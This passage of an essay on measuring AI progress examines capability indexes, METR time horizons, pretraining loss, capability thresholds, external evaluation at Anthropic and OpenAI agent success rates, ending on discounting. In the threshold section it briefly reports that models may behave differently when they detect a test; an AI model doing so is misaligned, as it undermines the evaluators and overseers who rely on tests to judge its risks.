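The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary too, which is harmless in itself. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The current index sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, a change like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But Epoch AI also calls the scale linear. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a steeper trend means faster progress.

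People's impressions don't clearly support this. According to Lewis, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 under the original method, although many people were less impressed by the later step. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step feel smaller, or that there was too little data on early models.

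Scores would have a better claim to equal units if every test question had the same discrimination, because one unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on all of them. Chess ratings work this way, since a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level. But AI benchmarks differ too much in discrimination. According to Epoch AI, a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Lewis says that even if somebody collected questions with equal discrimination, the unit would measure success at answering those questions. That hardly matters in chess, where being good mostly means winning games, but being good at mathematics involves more than answering test questions.

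### How a choice of tests can bend a trend

A benchmark with high discrimination makes small differences look large. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive within a narrow range of capability, while 1,000 questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range with less sensitivity at each level.

Suppose capability rises by one unit a year. A model that starts at 50% will reach 62% after a year on a benchmark with α = 0.5, and 88% on one with α = 2. If researchers switch from the first benchmark to the second, progress will seem to speed up even though capability is still rising at the same rate. A switch in the other direction could hide a real acceleration.

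The index is supposed to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's discrimination. This works only if all the benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis explains that if the shapes can vary freely, the data determine the models' order but not the distances between them.

Whether the units are equal matters for a widely reported acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year around April, a factor of 1.95. METR's doubling time seemed to fall from seven months to four at about the same time. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

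Another explanation, from Lewis, is that many new benchmarks appeared around then in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice if he left out a step in Epoch's method that pulls the estimates towards zero. METR's suite has a similar change in the kind of task. About the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short single actions, and the trend steepens roughly where models finish these and start on longer tasks. A long task needs many short steps in a row to go right, so a small improvement in each step can greatly improve the chance of finishing.

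In an experiment, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR also tried other reasonable curves, which changed the model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

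Lewis doesn't claim to have disproved the acceleration, since his evidence also fits a real speed-up that the index measured correctly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for an acceleration on four measures and found no sign of it on WeirdML V2. Lewis thinks this fits the idea that benchmarks with high discrimination caused the bend in the other trends, because WeirdML has low discrimination. Epoch AI suggests that the cause may be the test's conditions, because models get five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on that setting. The existing results can't distinguish between these explanations.

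Ho and colleagues also caution that their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they ran it on simulated data in which progress never sped up. In the real data, the change fell just short of their twofold threshold.

### A stretch where extra minutes hardly matter

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which systems passed it, and let the relation between difficulty and human time follow a flexible curve.

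Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time tasks take humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

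The flexible curve also better predicted results on families of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back, by all twelve of their measures. Much of the improvement came from systems of roughly GPT-4's generation, whose horizons fall in or near the flat stretch. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding doesn't overturn the recent trend. Nguyen and Fithian argue that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

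Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's original horizons almost exactly on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996), more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore reflect the ability to pass METR's tasks better than it reflects the length of those tasks. On this reading, a straight line on the chart means that the odds of success on any given task are multiplied by about the same factor each year, which is a reasonable unit for this set of tasks.

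Longer tasks may not follow the same pattern. The suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed stops at about 30 hours, and another flat stretch could lie beyond that. Moving from one-week tasks to ten-week tasks might take very little improvement if the curve is flat there, or a great deal if it is steep.

### IQ and a moving population

Psychologists have had similar trouble with human scores. On an IQ test, 100 is the average for a person's age group in a sample the publisher tested. The publisher assigns the other scores so that they form a bell curve. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because the publisher spaced the scores that way, and they may not reflect equal differences in intelligence.

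The sample also goes out of date. In 1984 the psychologist James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken both an older and a newer test. They scored higher against the older samples, and he calculated that the average American had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Renorming, in which publishers reset the average to 100 with each new sample, had hidden the rise. Researchers later found similar gains in many countries and named them the Flynn effect.

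If IQ points are equal units of intelligence, a gain of 3 points a decade means the average American of a century ago would score about 70 today, around the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes half the population was intellectually disabled. The gains were also uneven, large on abstract puzzles and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. People had clearly improved at something, but the number of points didn't show how much more intelligent they had become.

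AI indexes link old and new tests much as Flynn did, through subjects who took both. Growth stays visible in Epoch AI's index because Epoch fixes the scores of two models instead of resetting the average. But if the newer tests put more weight on skills that have improved quickly, the index will rise faster than other skills improve. Lewis mentions a closer parallel in schools, where researchers combine tests for different ages into one scale. The method they choose affects whether older children seem to learn faster or slower than younger ones, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

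### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

An earlier dispute about language models also concerned the choice of scale. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, that seemed to be missing from small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that the abruptness often came from the scoring rule.

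Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. It almost never succeeds when p is 50%, but it succeeds 11% of the time when p is 80%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore leave the score near zero for a long time and then raise it sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic scores mostly became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

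This explains the leaps, but they are still real. An accountant has no use for a sum with nine digits right out of ten, so a model that goes from getting 11% of sums entirely right to 90% has become useful in a way the digit-by-digit score doesn't show. The smooth curve of digit-by-digit scores is better for forecasting, while the steep curve of whole-answer scores is better for deciding whether to rely on the model. Lewis's explanation for the bend in METR's trend uses the same arithmetic, with the steps of a long task in place of digits.

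### Predicting text as a rival scale

Pretraining loss measures progress without benchmark questions. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss on text it hasn't seen is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

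OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the company's losses on a private dataset. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, these losses correspond to a rise in the typical probability given to the right token from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects loss to remain informative for longer than benchmarks do, since running GPT-2 on most of today's tests would make little sense.

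Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models and come from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one year at the second.

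This doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of that improvement came from training after pretraining and from reasoning before answering, which OpenAI acknowledges does not reduce loss. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

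Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of 0. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement a given reduction is. If the minimum were 0.60, a model that went from 0.76 to 0.68 would have removed half of its avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same reduction would have removed only about a sixth. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

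Losses are also hard to compare when models split text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens contain 10% more text, its loss per token will be 10% higher even if it predicts the text equally well. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens were longer, the published figures would understate early progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape comes from the measurement, though thezvi doubts this.

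Even if the measurement is sound, the steep rise may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so the results of two years of research arrived at once. This is a guess, but it broadly fits OpenAI's own account, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation.

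### What several imperfect scales can settle

Rankings change little when researchers use a different method. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model, with equal discrimination for every task, to a different collection of results and recovered much the same order as Epoch's index. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared two quite different curves for how success falls as mathematical programming problems get longer. The two rankings of models agreed closely, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude. The direction of a finding can also stay the same when the scale changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how far the models in academic papers trail the leading ones, and its main finding kept the same direction when it replaced Epoch's index with either of two others.

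Agreement between two scales is good evidence about pace only if they don't share the same error. Epoch's index and METR's horizons both point to an acceleration in 2024, but they rely on similar kinds of tasks. Loss doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions, and it shows no comparable change until 2026. The scales may all be right, since reasoning can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss. If so, progress in post-training sped up in 2024 and progress in pretraining sped up in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers benchmarks alongside AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing.

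A twofold acceleration could disappear if the unit had shrunk by half, and Lewis's figures for newer benchmarks suggest a distortion of about that size if the index failed to correct for it. A sevenfold change is harder to explain this way. If loss is approaching its floor, each unit represents more improvement than before, so the sevenfold figure would understate the change. It is therefore fairly safe to say that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the years before, although "seven times" applies only to loss.

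METR's investigation of Anthropic supports a claim of similar strength. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from a scale like Epoch's. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and thought the data also fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Both readings include an acceleration but would lead to different forecasts.

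We can answer some questions about distance without any unit of capability. If one company's best model reaches a score in June that another company's model reached in February, the first company is four months behind on that test. This remains true however we stretch the scale, and we don't need a logistic curve to work it out. If the previous delay was a year, the second company's lead has shrunk. But the delay only measures time, so a customer who wants to know how much better the leading model is will still have to try both.

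## Capability thresholds and evidence from systems at work

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger precautions apply. A developer may not care whether a new model is 10% or 50% better than the last one, as long as it can't yet do something dangerous. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised extra security before releasing any model that could help a state with moderate resources develop chemical and biological weapons. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic would also respond if a model could do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers or speed up AI development too much.

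### Why "not yet" is harder to prove than "already"

A threshold turns a growing quantity into a yes-or-no question. An ordinal scale is enough to answer it, because we only need to know whether a model is above or below the threshold. Showing that a model is above it requires different evidence from showing that it is below.

Suppose the threshold is breaking into a well-defended computer network. One real success proves that the model can do it, but failures prove much less. If the model fails 300 times out of 300, its chance of success per attempt could still be 1%, because a model with that chance would fail all 300 attempts about one time in twenty. Someone who ran it 10,000 times would then expect about 100 successes. Better elicitation might also have raised the chance.

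To claim that a model has not reached a capability threshold, a developer needs an upper limit on what the model could do under any conditions a user might arrange. Saturated benchmarks no longer provide that limit for the strongest models, for which developers need it most.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors this significantly limits its ability to assess safety. The company added that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that it may discover these capabilities only after releasing the models and after serious incidents.

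It can also be hard to prove that a model has already reached a capability threshold. No single task can show that a model could replace a researcher, whose job mixes many kinds of work over months. Showing that a model has or hasn't reached such a threshold requires broad evidence.

### The survey of 16 researchers

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for the tests Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research abilities in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague who works remotely. They said no, and Anthropic treated the model as below the capability threshold.

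Even if 16 randomly chosen people all say no, as many as one in six of their colleagues might disagree. A larger survey would fix that, but it wouldn't help if everyone made the same mistake. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

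This bias might make the researchers' "no" more convincing, since people who overrate a model's help would be more likely to say that it could do the job. But the question was about complete automation. A researcher who could hand over nine-tenths of her work would still have to answer no, although she might get through ten times as much. METR raised a related objection that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

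Answers about speed have pointed the other way. A critic quoted by wunan notes that in one Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), heavy users reported a median doubling of their productivity, while all the tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The critic suspected that the users were exaggerating but thought the card did little to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon. A developer that accepts its staff's judgment that the model can't replace them needs a reason to reject their report that it has doubled their output.

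### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, work with its data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, counts of code, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key people.

The main public evidence for METR's estimate that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, at 1.3 to 3.

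METR's result depends partly on newer internal models that nobody outside the company can try. Including them makes its figure higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given earlier in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both explanations could be partly right, because a company can hire more people or buy more computing power for experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. Naam adds that much of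 Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't raise the whole company's productivity by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

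Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the gain from code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output may have grown less than that. If it grew with the square root of the amount of code, for example, it would have risen by a factor of 2.8. Kwa found that output per researcher more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is a large assumption, since AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

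In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the doubling may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Earlier progress might also have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the doubling.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means the public can see only one index and has to trust METR about the rest.

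### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in an earlier amendment the company had said only that it might soon meet the threshold.

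Naam describes the threshold as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Observation alone could not settle whether Anthropic had reached it, because METR's range extends to both sides of the threshold. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by 1.8. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. She and the company were judging a quantity close to the threshold, with an error much larger than the remaining distance.

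By relying on future models, which may not exist yet, Anthropic counted its own potential to develop them. This is sensible if precautions take months to prepare, because a company that waits for proof will start too late. Anthropic had also admitted that it had not always noticed accelerations promptly. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how fast AI development was moving, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

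The disadvantage is that the declaration is hard to disprove. If the next models bring no further acceleration, Anthropic could say that the ones after them will. If Anthropic slows down in response, a correct warning could look like a false alarm. And a company about to sell shares has mixed motives for telling investors that its technology will soon improve faster.

Such a declaration would be testable if it included a number and a deadline. Anthropic's index rose by about 13.6 points a year before the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview. If the company had predicted twice that rate, the prediction would be only 6.8 points above the old trend after six months. Mythos Preview alone scored 5.8 points above that trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released after it, scored only 1 point above. One unusually good model could therefore look like a lasting change. After a year the gap would be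 13.6 points, and a single release would be much less likely to explain it.

Even then, the index wouldn't show how much of the growth was due to AI. Anthropic could find out more by giving randomly chosen research teams an older model for a few months and comparing their results with everyone else's. This would slow its progress somewhat, which is presumably why companies prefer surveys.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

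OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents succeed at work its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Nobody chose these tasks to make a good test, so the figures avoid one common complaint about benchmarks, but they also lack the control that a benchmark provides.

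In its September report, OpenAI explains that an AI program judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the time a person would need was estimated rather than measured. The charts left out tasks whose outcome the program couldn't determine, which can change the success rate a good deal. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 32 succeed, 38 fail and 30 are unclear. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

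Human help also complicates the count. From January to July, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, while the November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. This difference may explain how OpenAI could say in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, when its agents were still failing most shorter assignments without help.

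Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

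Because researchers decide what to delegate, the overall rate could rise without any change in the agents. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the rates above give 36% overall. If monitoring grows to three-fifths of the tasks, the overall rate becomes 57%. OpenAI's September report says that monitoring was among the fastest-growing uses, but also that people handed over harder and longer work as they came to trust the agents, which would lower the rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, and without a fixed sample of tasks nobody can tell which effect is larger.

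### Whether daily work contradicts the benchmarks

Naam bases his case against benchmark forecasts on figures such as the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. That length is about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after an upward adjustment for impossible requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes in similar data from Google. The usual method of extrapolating METR's horizons from Epoch's index gives a length 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

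METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because a company's own staff work much faster than the people METR times. Dividing the observed gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which could easily come from the messiness of real work.

Whether the gap is growing depends on the chosen success rate. We can check this roughly by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints).

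| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, task length doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest results. At 80%, it hardly changed, as Naam says. The 80% lengths are uncertain because they are far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, and two points per curve is very little data.

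A few impossible tasks could produce this pattern. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on the October curve this cuts the length to about a third. Better models would still fail the impossible tasks. Naam corrects for them and thinks the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions, but the size of the correction is an estimate.

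The choice between 50% and 80% also depends on the decision. A manager who can't check an agent's work needs a high success rate, but a criminal who can try a thousand times can succeed with a very low one. Short horizons at 80% are therefore weak evidence that a system is below a misuse threshold. Research is in between, since an agent that fails half the time can still speed it up if its failures are easy to spot.

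Other evidence supports Naam. Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' logs show specific failures of judgement, which an automatically scored test would probably miss. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart against a critic who had extrapolated several benchmark trends to conclude that transformative AI is close.

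Those who expect rapid progress can accept nearly all of Naam's data. Naam himself says that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap that stayed the same size would delay progress by a year and a half. Slow growth over a few months is also a weak reason to expect a plateau. Every exponential trend must end eventually, but that doesn't tell us whether this one will end this year. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, written before Naam's article, describes a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's results in early 2026 and predicted that they would level off. The next model released did far better than the team's curve predicted.

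Naam's strongest point is about what a threshold refers to. If a regulator sets one at a month of work, it matters a great deal whether that means a month of METR's tasks or a month of office work.

### Estimating when a model will reach the line

Suppose the regulator chooses METR's kind of task and sets the line at a time horizon of 160 hours. This is about a working month, which METR's Megan Kinniment put at 167 hours in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. If the best model's horizon is now h hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the time left is

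months = 3.6 × log₂(160 / h)

The table applies this to both ends of Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (taking 5.3 hours as the lower end), to METR's 12-hour estimate for that model, and to GPT-6 Astra's working week of about 40 hours.

| Horizon now (hours) | Times it must double | Months until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 66 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

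With the same model, trend and threshold, the crossing could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 months away. This calculation assumes that the doubling time is exact. If the doubling time were five months, as in the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, the range would be about 6 to 25 months. Faster growth makes the date more certain, because each doubling that we are unsure about takes less time, but it also leaves less time to prepare.

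Errors of this size explain some of the disagreement about the near future. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi observes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift dates greatly. After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters moved up their forecasts for fully automated AI research. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of it happening in 2027 below 50%, and warned against plans that depend on it happening, or not happening, that year.

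### How to decide without an upper limit

A developer could act well before a model reaches the 160-hour line. Opus 4.6's upper limit was 5.5 times its estimated horizon, so to be safe the developer would have to act when the estimate reached 160 / 5.5, or 29 hours. Models also improve between assessments. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, and in six months a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.2 times. Allowing for both lowers the line to about 9 hours. Opus 4.6 was already above that in February 2026, when models might have been 18 months from actually reaching 160 hours.

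Whether that is too cautious depends on the precaution. Tightening security a year early costs money, but the added security will still be useful later if nothing else changes. Stopping development a year early would cost far more, and a company is unlikely to do it just because a measurement is uncertain. Wide margins therefore work best for cheap precautions. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also leaves a lot to judgement. thezvi reads it as a plan that the company can change at any time, so that crossing a threshold mostly starts an argument about what to do.

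Expert judgement can account for things that no test covers, but the experts have been wrong about this too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their errors were at least easy to see because they had given numbers, whereas nobody could later check the answers that Anthropic's 16 researchers gave.

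Better questions might make surveys about AI's usefulness more accurate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The trade was hypothetical, but imagining the loss of four in ten colleagues probably makes people think harder than a quick poll does.

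Resident evaluators can see evidence that a company won't publish, and they have less stake in the result. METR accepts donations but no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. McCandlish says that Anthropic is also bringing in embedded evaluators as part of a commitment to pacing AI development. METR's experience suggests that such evaluators can correct a company's public account, as METR did with the August report. Much depends on the terms of the arrangement, since METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence but not what the evidence was. Even with complete access, evaluators can't set an upper limit on a model's capability if no existing test is hard enough.

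A threshold can also be a rate of change, as Anthropic's is. This avoids having to decide how much capability is too much, but it requires comparable units over time and a fair starting period. Where Epoch AI found an acceleration, reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as others, but several different curves fitted so well that it couldn't determine a precise rate. A company that is behind can double its pace by catching up, while the leader may be improving faster than anyone without speeding up. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 for leading models since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI has some of the strongest models in the world, but its rate is only 17% higher, far short of double.

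A rate threshold also misses steady growth. If capability rose by the same amount every year, it would never trigger a rule about acceleration, however high it got. A regulator who also worries about what models can do would still need to set a threshold for capability itself, and would need some way to tell whether a model has crossed it.

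## How a process without an end could be valued

A regulator who knew exactly how far a system had come would still have to decide whether it would be good for the system to go further. Bacteria in a hospital may evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another. Microbiologists can measure this by counting the drugs that each strain survives, but nobody wants the resistance to increase. People can also value a process without measuring it, as parents do when they are glad that a child is growing up.

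The worth of a process is a separate question from how far it has gone. If the process never ends, its worth is hard to judge even when we know how much good each year will bring.

### Adding up forever

Suppose a process brings some good this year and 3% more each year after that. If we simply add up all the years, the total is infinite. Economists usually avoid this by discounting, which means giving later value less weight. At a discount rate of 4%, next year's value counts for 1/1.04 of what it would count for today. Each year then contributes 1.03/1.04 as much as the year before, and the endless series adds up to

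1 / (1 − 1.03/1.04) = 104

times the first year's value. At a rate of 3.1% the total is 1,031 times the first year's value, and at 3% it is infinite, because every year contributes the same amount. So a change of less than one percentage point makes the process ten times as valuable, and a further tenth of a point leaves it with no finite value at all.

The total is less sensitive to the discount rate if value grows more slowly than ability. For example, if each doubling of ability brings the same extra benefit, any discount rate above zero gives a finite total, though someone still has to choose the rate.

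Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, thought the discount rate on future well-being should be zero. In 1928 he asked how much of its output a nation should save, and he called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible", a result of weak imagination. At a discount rate of 4% a year, one life today would count for as much as 50 lives a century from now, or more than 300 million lives 500 years from now.

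Ramsey had sounded quite different in an earlier after-dinner talk, saying that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his own feelings about the future in the talk and discussing what a society should do in the paper.

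Henry Sidgwick, an earlier utilitarian, accepted one reason to give the future less weight, namely that future people may never exist. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that everything ends, a process that brings the same good every year can be expected to bring about 1,000 years' worth of that good in total. But this discount is too small to make the expected total finite for the process that grows by 3%, because the good expected from it each year still rises by about 2.9%.

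A definite end date would make the total finite but still hard to estimate. With 3% annual growth and no discounting, the last hundred years of a very long process contain about 95% of its value, so an error of a century in the end date changes the total by a factor of about 19.

The best argument for discounting is that without it, each generation can be obliged to save almost everything for later generations, who should do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) works through a simple economy in which savings earn 5% a year and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People in this economy should save 40% of their output at the 3% discount rate that William Nordhaus used in his work on climate change, and 98% at Nicholas Stern's rate of 0.1%. As the rate approaches zero, the share they should save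 approaches 100%.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded that it is foolish to adopt a principle like Ramsey's before checking its consequences. That is good advice, but the 98% saving rate doesn't show that later people matter less. It may show that a plain sum puts too little weight on equality, since it demands great sacrifices from the early, poorer generations. William Cline gave later people equal weight by using a discount rate of zero, but assumed that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. His figures give a saving rate of 67%, which is still higher than any country's.

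### Ranking without a total

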